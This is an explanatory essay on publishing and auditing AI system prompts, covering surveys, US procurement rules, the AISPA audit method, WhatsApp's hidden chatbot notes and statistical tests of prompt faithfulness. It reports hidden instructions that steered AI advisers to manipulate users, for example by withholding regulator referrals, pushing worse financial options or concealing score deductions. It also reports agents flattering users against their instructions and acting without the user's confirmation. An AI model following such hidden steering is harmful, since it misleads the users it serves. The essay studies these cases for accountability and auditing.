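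Few people will read these documents in full. In *Claude's System Prompt*, Breunig (2025) counted 16,739 words in a leaked prompt for Claude, including its tool descriptions, and 2,218 in ChatGPT's prompt for the model o4-mini. At 240 words a minute, Claude's would take about 70 minutes to read. Newer prompts differ greatly in content. AI World found about 2,500 words on safety restrictions and users' wellbeing in Fable 5's prompt, while Grok's and Qwen's were short.

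Only a few people need to read every line of a published prompt, as long as they can report what they find. Willison turned Anthropic's archive into files that show exactly which words changed between versions. A program checks for new prompts daily, and an OpenAI model summarises the changes. He chose a competitor's model because the instructions in Claude's prompt might affect how Claude summarised them. According to one summary, Fable 5.1's prompt had dropped rules against encouraging users to keep talking. Someone concerned about dependence on chatbots would want to investigate that change. Readers can check such a summary only if the company publishes the full text.

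### What users want to see

Neumann and colleagues studied the question in two stages for a paper at CHI 2026, a conference on human–computer interaction. They first collected 1,309 system prompts from company publications and popular GitHub collections. About 85% were for chatbots with a single purpose, such as teaching beginners German. The researchers coded a small set by hand, then used a language model to help group the instructions in all of them. They arrived at seven topics:

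- the AI's role and identity
- its capabilities
- communication style
- compliance, safety and security
- deployment and operation, including tools
- values and principles
- the quality of responses

They then surveyed 109 English-speaking users, showing them real examples from each topic. Of these users, 68% definitely wanted transparency about system prompts, 21% wanted it in certain situations and 11% didn't want it. Several of those who said it depended mentioned sensitive data, or legal, medical and financial advice. Of all respondents, 73% considered security risks a valid argument against transparency, and 57% said the same of misuse.

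They disagreed about the format. The complete prompt was the most popular choice at 27%, followed by a summary of the whole prompt at 23%. Preferences also depended on where the information would appear. For a settings page, 47% chose the complete text, but summaries were the most popular choice for the start of a new chat. About 60% wanted information when they first used a product, and 55% wanted it when the company updated the system. A deployer could meet most of these wishes with a short summary at first use, a notice of important changes and a link to the full text in the settings.

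When respondents chose particular topics to see, compliance and response quality came first, at about 20% each. Deployment and operation, which includes the instructions about tools, came last at 8%. That low figure is a weak reason to leave out tool descriptions, because users can't easily tell in advance which technical block contains a rule they would care about. Claude's rules for ending a conversation, for example, were apparently in a technical block.

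The survey is better evidence about format than about the strength of demand. Respondents could ask for more information without giving anything up, and the researchers did not measure whether they would open a published prompt. Respondents also probably knew more about AI than most people. About 78% used it at least several times a week, and only 12% had been unaware that system prompts existed. The researchers acknowledge that they measured stated preferences and that the results may not apply outside Western countries.

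### US federal purchasing rules

Neumann and colleagues mention governments that require vendors to disclose system prompts. The main American rules are looser. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Under the neutrality principle, a developer may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

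Under the order, vendors can show that they are open about such judgments by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents, so a vendor could comply without disclosing its prompt. The order also directs officials to avoid demanding model weights and other sensitive technical data where practicable. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke these terms and didn't correct the problem in time, the vendor must pay for removing the system.

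The White House Office of Management and Budget issued detailed instructions in December 2025, in its memorandum M-26-04, and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. At a minimum, agencies had to obtain four things from a vendor:

1. an acceptable use policy
2. a document describing the model, system or data
3. guidance for users
4. a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

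The system prompt isn't on this list, so an agency that wants to read it has to ask for more than the minimum.

These disclosures go to the agency, and the rules don't require anyone to publish them. A federal employee using the product might therefore never see the system prompt, although publishing it would be a simple way to show users any ideological judgments it contains. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly asks signatories to include the system prompt in a report to the regulator.

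The penalties could also discourage candour. "Ideological" is a contested word, and a vendor may worry that an official will object to a line about diversity or climate change. The vendor could remove the line and train the model to behave the same way, so the agency would see only a neutral-looking prompt. To detect this, the agency would have to test the model's answers as well as read its prompt.

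## Auditing system prompts and checking that they are real

Someone who obtains a product's system prompt can judge from the text alone whether its instructions are acceptable, but she needs access to the product or to the company's records to check that the product really runs on them.

### Marking a prompt line by line

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AISPA*, set out a method for auditing the text (the name stands for Artificial Intelligence System Prompt Assurance). An auditor works as follows:

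1. She divides the prompt into passages that each give one instruction. Most are single sentences.
2. She sets aside the product's core logic, meaning instructions it couldn't work without, such as one to store users' preferences with a memory tool. If a safeguard comes attached, such as never storing sensitive information, she keeps the safeguard.
3. She decides which of eight dimensions each remaining passage concerns. Some passages concern several.
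4. For each of those dimensions, she marks the passage protective (+1) or problematic (−1).

The examples below paraphrase instructions in real prompts:

| Dimension | Protective instruction | Problematic instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Never imply that you have a human body or human experiences | Never say that you are an AI |
| Truthfulness | Never lie or make things up | Skip a trigger that makes no sense, and don't tell the user |
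| Privacy | Warn users that others will see the data they share | Work the user's personal information into answers without explanation |
| Safe actions | Never suggest harmful commands | If a command doesn't produce the expected output, assume it succeeded |
| User agency | Do what the user asked and nothing more | Steer the conversation somewhere new without being asked |
| Unsafe requests | Put safety rules above users' requests | Place no limits on dark or violent sexual fiction |
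| Harm prevention | Respond to a user's distress before anything else | Refuse to discuss emotional topics, and offer no support |
| Fairness | Adapt your tone but stay polite and neutral | Consider yourself uncensored, even if you offend people |

In the invented prompt for the accounting tool, the instruction to ignore names, sex, age and ethnicity would get a protective mark for fairness, and the instruction to give a reason for each score would probably get one for truthfulness. In the hidden line, the order to conceal the 15-point deduction for a career gap is plainly problematic. The deduction itself isn't core logic under Lin and colleagues' definition, because the tool would still rank CVs without it. But the vendor could argue that it is, like any other scoring rule, and an auditor who agreed would leave out the instruction that hurt the applicant most.

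The method is also designed to protect users, and the user of a hiring tool is the recruiter. Of the eight dimensions, only fairness clearly covers applicants. An auditor of such a tool should therefore mark each instruction for its effect on applicants as well as on recruiters.

### What 88 prompts contained

Lin and colleagues applied the method to prompts from 88 commercial products, including 37 general chatbots and 25 coding assistants. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed passages and marks, and six trained annotators accepted, rejected or added to them. Three experts then reviewed the results together. They kept a mark of "problematic" only if all three agreed, because a mistaken one could damage a company's reputation. The count of problematic instructions is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

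All but one of the products (98.9%) had at least one protective instruction, but only 21 (about 24%) had protective instructions in all eight dimensions. Fourteen of those 21 were general chatbots. Thirty-four products had at least one problematic instruction, or 38.6%, which the paper rounds to "roughly 40%". These instructions most commonly concerned user agency, often because a coding assistant or agent was instructed to carry out its plan without asking the user to confirm.

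The paper reports a total of 3,249 instructions, but its description of the dataset lists 2,420 marks on 1,818 separate passages. It doesn't explain the difference. The percentages of products don't depend on which total is right.

Only 74 of the 2,420 marks are problematic. The researchers calculated the reported agreement between annotators, 0.933, from 20 randomly chosen passages that all six annotators marked before dividing up the work. If those passages had the same mix as the final dataset, they would have contained fewer than one problematic mark on average. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often people agree that an instruction is harmful, which is the judgment a company would dispute.

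The experts also set aside 29 passages they found worrying but not clearly wrong. Some instructed a chatbot to imitate a human as closely as possible, and others let users override its default behaviour. One prompt instructed the model never to end a conversation or suggest ending it. A lonely user might welcome that or come to depend on the product.

Prompts grew from about 9,000 characters on average in 2024 to more than 30,000 by the end of 2025, and protective marks rose from 15.0 to 38.4 per product. Lin and colleagues present this as progress, but the prompts grew faster than the protections, which fell from about 1.7 to fewer than 1.3 marks per 1,000 characters. The share of products with a problematic instruction fell from 67% in early 2025 to 19% in the third quarter, then rose to 29% in the fourth. Each quarter's figure covers different products, which may explain part of these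 changes.

Anthropic's products did best, with an average of 62.3 protective marks and 0.1 problematic ones. Venice was the only company whose prompts had more problematic marks (3.0) than protective ones (2.0). An Anthropic model proposed the marks, so it may have been better at recognising protections worded like those in Anthropic's own prompts. The human reviewers could correct this, but having another company's model propose marks too would have been a better check.

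### How far to trust leaked prompts

Lin and colleagues took the prompts from six public collections of leaked and officially published texts. A leaked prompt may be out of date or invented, so the researchers looked for the same product's prompt in the other collections. The collections' maintainers also said they check prompts for consistency.

The paper reports a match for 50 of the 88 prompts, while the other 38 appeared in only one collection. The overlap was above 70% for 22 of the matched prompts and almost complete for 8. The paper describes the overlap as high, but that is a generous description because only a quarter of all the prompts passed 70%.

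A low overlap between collections doesn't prove that a prompt is fake. One collection's prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 had 102,000 characters and another's had 237,000, because the longer one included full tool descriptions. Even if the longer text contained every character of the shorter one, the researchers' formula would give an overlap of only 60%. A high overlap doesn't prove that a prompt is genuine either, since one collection may have copied another. A dated official text is better evidence of what a company says it uses. Auditors should label leaked prompts as leaked when they report results.

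The sample also favours products whose prompts leak easily or whose users are technically skilled. The 38.6% figure can't be generalised beyond these 88 products.

### Why counting instructions doesn't measure behaviour

A vendor can improve its count without changing what its tool does. Lin and colleagues calculate a balance for each prompt, where *P* is the number of protective marks and *N* the number of problematic ones:

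(P − N) / (P + N)

If the accounting tool has two protective marks and one problematic one, its balance is 1/3, or 33%. The vendor could raise the balance to 11/13, or 85%, by adding ten standard sentences such as "Never make things up", but the tool would still deduct 15 points for a career gap. A company could also put its safeguards into the model's training or its software, where an auditor reading the prompt wouldn't count them.

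Models also follow some instructions much better than others. Harari (2026), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, compared the system prompt of a career-advice agent built on GPT-4o with all 17,930 of its turns in two studies. The agent kept to easily checked rules, such as a limit on reply length. But it was told not to flatter participants, and it praised them in half of its turns. It was also told to challenge them gently, and it almost never did. An AISPA auditor would probably have marked the rule against flattery as protective.

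In the trial, people who used the agent were less committed to their career plans afterward than people who answered the same questions in a written survey. Survey respondents gave each decision once, whereas the agent asked again when someone hesitated. The participants it pressed most were the most doubtful afterward, though they may have hesitated because they already had doubts.

More detailed instructions don't necessarily improve a model's work. *Scientific Agents* (Kassis, 2026) tested Gemini 3.8 Flash with long prompts describing particular scientific professions and with "You are a helpful assistant". Across nine sets of science questions, the long prompts changed accuracy by −0.6 percentage points, with an interval from −1.5 to +0.2. On 60 bioinformatics problems that required tools, the model solved 46.7% with the profession prompt and 56.7% without it, mainly because it ran out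 of time or tokens more often with the profession prompt. These results cover only one model, but they are a reason not to treat a long, expert-sounding prompt as evidence of an expert product.

Auditing a system prompt line by line is most useful for finding instructions that nobody should have written. An order to conceal a deduction, for example, is objectionable even if the model sometimes disobeys it. Before crediting a company for a protective instruction, an auditor should test whether the model follows it.

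### Confidential review or publication

Lin and colleagues accept that companies have some legitimate reasons to keep prompts private, including protection from attackers. They propose that developers submit each prompt to an independent auditor before deployment. The auditor would check it against common standards for manipulation, conflicts of interest, safety and fairness. A prompt that passed could receive a certificate. If a prompt failed, its developer would get a detailed report on how to fix it. The public could see which products had certificates but could not read the prompts.

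Confidential review could cover more text than publication does, because a vendor might show an auditor scoring rules, tool descriptions and fraud checks that it would leave out of a public version. A certificate would also give a quick signal to users who don't read prompts.

But the public would have to trust the auditor. New York's hiring audits are a reason for caution, because the researchers who collected them found no published audit in which the auditor had failed a tool. Prompts also change often, and a certificate covers only the version the auditor reviewed. The auditor would have to review every change, whereas a company can publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

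A certificate also hides disagreements over borderline instructions. If the auditor approves a companion chatbot that is told never to end a conversation, a parent who would have objected to that instruction never learns about it. Publishing the prompt would let her read the instruction and decide for herself.

Companies could both publish the rules that affect people and submit the complete text for confidential review. The auditor could also publish a fingerprint of the text she reviewed, like the ones described earlier for training documents. An inspector who later obtained the text in use could compute its fingerprint and check whether it matched the published one.

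Lasser (2026) suggests in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?* that inspecting a company's prompts could become one of the most revealing compliance checks, because a company that advertises its social responsibility would have to show whether it had given its AI agents the same values. The inspection works only if the inspector sees everything the model receives.

### The hidden notes in WhatsApp's help pages

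In *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator*, Saltman (2026) reports that his company, Redact, which sells data-deletion software, discovered instructions for an AI system in WhatsApp's help pages. The instructions never appeared on screen. Redact noticed them on 8 October 2026, then read all 545 pages linked from the help centre and found 102 hidden notes on 80 of them.

Most of the instructions hidden in WhatsApp's help pages were routine, such as clarifying terms that people confuse or directing a question to the right page. One protected both children and the company by telling the chatbot never to suggest entering a false age, according to The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026).

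A few notes were against users' interests. WhatsApp lets people delete an account only from the app on their main phone, so someone who has lost the phone or the number can't do it. According to the visible help page, WhatsApp would delete such a user's account automatically, generally after 120 days of disuse, or 365 in the United States. The hidden note on that page repeated the waiting periods and included the instruction "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." Under another instruction in the note, the chatbot was not to suggest that WhatsApp could delete the account manually.

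When a user mentioned a lawyer, a court or legal action, a hidden note on the page about reporting and blocking told the chatbot not to discuss privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, even if the user brought them up. WhatsApp's own privacy policy for Europe tells users they can complain to the Irish Data Protection Commission or another regulator.

WhatsApp told *WIRED* that it had written the notes for its support chatbot and that they appeared in the pages because of a bug, which it had fixed. It said it wanted its chatbots to give advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice". By 18 October, it had removed all 102 notes.

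The explanation is reasonable for much of the note on legal action, because a chatbot that misinterprets privacy law could mislead people. It is weak for the note on deleting accounts. Telling someone that a regulator exists is hardly legal advice, and the company does so in its own policy. The bug explains how outsiders saw the notes, but not why WhatsApp wrote them.

Redact read the chatbot's instructions but not its answers, so nobody outside the company knows whether the chatbot followed the instructions. Redact also has a commercial interest in stories about how hard it is to delete data. But the notes aren't in doubt, since WhatsApp acknowledged them and the Internet Archive has copies.

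The case matters for prompt publication because the notes were in help pages. *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the page code around the notes contained the label "HelpContentGalaxyLLMInclude" (LLM means large language model). This suggests that WhatsApp's software gave the notes to the chatbot along with the help text. If so, WhatsApp could have published its chatbot's entire system prompt word for word, and received full marks for it from an AISPA auditor, without revealing the instruction about regulators.

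A company that wants a complete audit should therefore start from the text its software sends to the model in real conversations, with users' personal details removed, not from the file labelled "system prompt". The auditor can mark retrieved documents, tool descriptions and inserted reminders as she does the prompt. She should also ask for unusual conversations, because the note on legal action would matter only when somebody mentioned a lawyer or a court.

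### How much a hidden instruction can change

*Position is Power*, which found more bias when group information was in the system prompt, tested six models from 2024. The researchers told each model, either in the system prompt or in the user's message, that it was talking to a member of one of 50 groups, such as socialists, Muslims or people with a disability. The model then wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups, and software scored how negative each description was.

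For each group described, the researchers subtracted the least negative score from the most negative one across all audiences, then averaged these differences to measure bias. If a model described centrists with a negativity of 0.7 to nationalists and 0.1 to liberals, and the scores for every other audience fell in between, the figure for centrists would be 0.6.

The average was higher with the system prompt in five of the six models, by between 0.062 for the smaller Gemini model and 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o mini showed almost no difference (−0.003). When the system prompt identified the user as a nationalist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as people who "lack the courage and conviction" to defend the nation's values. It described them neutrally when the user gave the same information in a message.

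However, the researchers changed more than the position of the information. The system prompt also told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", and the user's message did not. This extra instruction may have caused much of the difference, so the experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of position than its title suggests. It is still good evidence that a sentence or two hidden from the user can change how a model describes other people.

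The researchers also asked the models to rank four cases for help, such as four patients waiting for an organ. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ. Four cases make six pairs, and without ties, τ is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by six. Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the patients A, C, B, D when the system prompt identified the user as Black, and A, B, C, D when the user's message did. Only B and C switched places, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67, but a patient in B's position might lose an organ because of that change. In five of the six models, the system prompt moved rankings further from the baseline than the user's message did. When the researchers only hinted at the user's identity, the larger models showed the opposite pattern.

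Hidden instructions can also influence people who make their own decisions. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) notes that people usually assume experts who delegate work to an AI agent still decide the important questions. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* with 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what. Each specialist used Claude Code to analyse data about a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end an advisory programme.

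The specialists faced four choices, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). For each choice, a hidden system prompt instructed the agent to argue for one option, picked at random. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent also had instructions to stay honest, not to falsify data and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

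The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If 86% choose option A when the agent favours A and 14% choose it when the agent favours B, changing the hidden prompt shifts the share choosing A by 72 percentage points, twice the 36-point gap between the specialists' rate and chance. When explaining their decisions afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

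The evidence on that recommendation is less clear. The agent's lean on whether to expand the programme shifted the specialists' answers by 17 points, but the shift was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). In an unplanned analysis, the four earlier leans alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. The instructions may therefore have worked mainly by steering the analysis.

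Lasser points out that the task was low-stakes and fairly neutral in its values, and suspects that people resist more when a decision matters to them. The specialists also had little reason to resist, since both options were reasonable. KIberblick adds that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. An effect of 72 points is too large for these weaknesses to explain, but it may be smaller in other work. The trial doesn't show that disclosure would help, because every participant had an agent with a hidden lean. Another trial could show half the participants the prompt and compare their choices with those of the rest.

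Customer satisfaction is poor evidence that a prompt serves the customer, because people don't reliably notice when hidden instructions work against them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted an AI adviser about financial or emotional decisions. Some advisers had a hidden objective to promote a worse option. These advisers shifted preferences towards worse options by up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios, and at least three-quarters of participants still called them helpful.

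### Checking that the published prompt is the one in use

An outsider can't read the text that a company's server sends to its model, but she can check whether the product behaves as it should under the published prompt. In 2025, Roman Levin and colleagues showed that even small changes to a system prompt can produce detectably different sets of answers. A test based on this idea works as follows:

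1. The tester sets up a reference system. She runs the same model through its programming interface with the published text as the system prompt, and fills in placeholders such as the date.
2. She writes questions that the published instructions should affect, along with some ordinary ones.
3. She puts each question to the product and the reference many times, starting a new conversation each time and alternating between the two.
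4. She turns the answers into numbers, such as a CV's score, the length of a reply or whether the model refused.
5. She calculates the difference between the product and the reference, and tests whether chance could explain it.
6. She runs two controls. Comparing the reference with itself should show no difference. Deleting a line from its prompt should produce one, and if it doesn't, the test is too weak to detect a missing line of that kind.

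A permutation test is a simple way to carry out step 5. If the product and the reference run on the same text, it shouldn't matter which answers carry which label. Software shuffles the labels within each question 9,999 times and recalculates the difference each time. If 12 of the shuffles give a difference at least as large as the original, then p = (12 + 1)/(9,999 + 1) = 0.0013, so chance is unlikely to explain the original difference.

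For the accounting tool, the tester could combine this with a paired test. She submits 50 CVs with an eight-month career gap and the same 50 without it, both to the tool and to a reference running on the four published lines. Suppose the gap lowers an applicant's score by an average of 2 points in the reference and 16 in the tool. If the extra drop has a standard deviation of 10 points across CVs, the standard error of its mean is 10/√50 ≈ 1.4 points. The 14-point difference is then about ten standard errors from zero, which chance can't plausibly explain.

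She still can't accuse the vendor of hiding a line, because other differences between the two systems could produce the same result:

| Other explanation | What the tester can do |
|---|---|
| The product runs a different model or version | Compare the version names that both return, and repeat the test with similar versions |
| The settings differ, such as randomness or time spent reasoning | Try several settings on the reference |
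| The product adds search results, memories or documents | Turn these features off where possible, and use a new account |
| A filter blocks or rewrites some answers | Count refusals and standard replies separately |
| The developer adds its own text to the programming interface | Ask the developer, and report this as a limitation if it won't say |
| The company gives different users different prompts | Repeat the test from several accounts |
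| The company changed the prompt during the test | Record the time of each answer, and compare early answers with late ones |

Services can run different models under the same name. In 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin tested 31 services offering Meta's Llama models and found that the answers from 11 of them differed statistically from those produced by the weights Meta released. A tester who used one of those services as a reference could wrongly conclude that a published prompt was false.

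A clear difference therefore shows that the product isn't simply this model running on this text. The vendor can then explain what else it adds. If the tester suspects that the product penalizes career gaps, she can add that rule to the reference prompt and run the comparison again. A close match would make her explanation more plausible, though another rule could have the same effect.

Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because some instructions apply only in rare situations. If a hidden rule affects one question in 1,000, a tester who asks 500 random questions has a 61% chance of never triggering it (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). She is more likely to trigger it if she asks about subjects where the company's interests conflict with the user's. For a support chatbot, these would include complaints, refunds, regulators and lawyers.

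An auditor or regulator with access to the company's records can avoid most of this guesswork. She can choose a random sample of conversations, obtain the full text that the software sent to the model in each, and compare it with the published prompt character by character. The company shouldn't choose the sample or reconstruct the text for her, since it might use the official prompt instead of the one that was running. These logs would also show whether WhatsApp's notes ever reached its chatbot.
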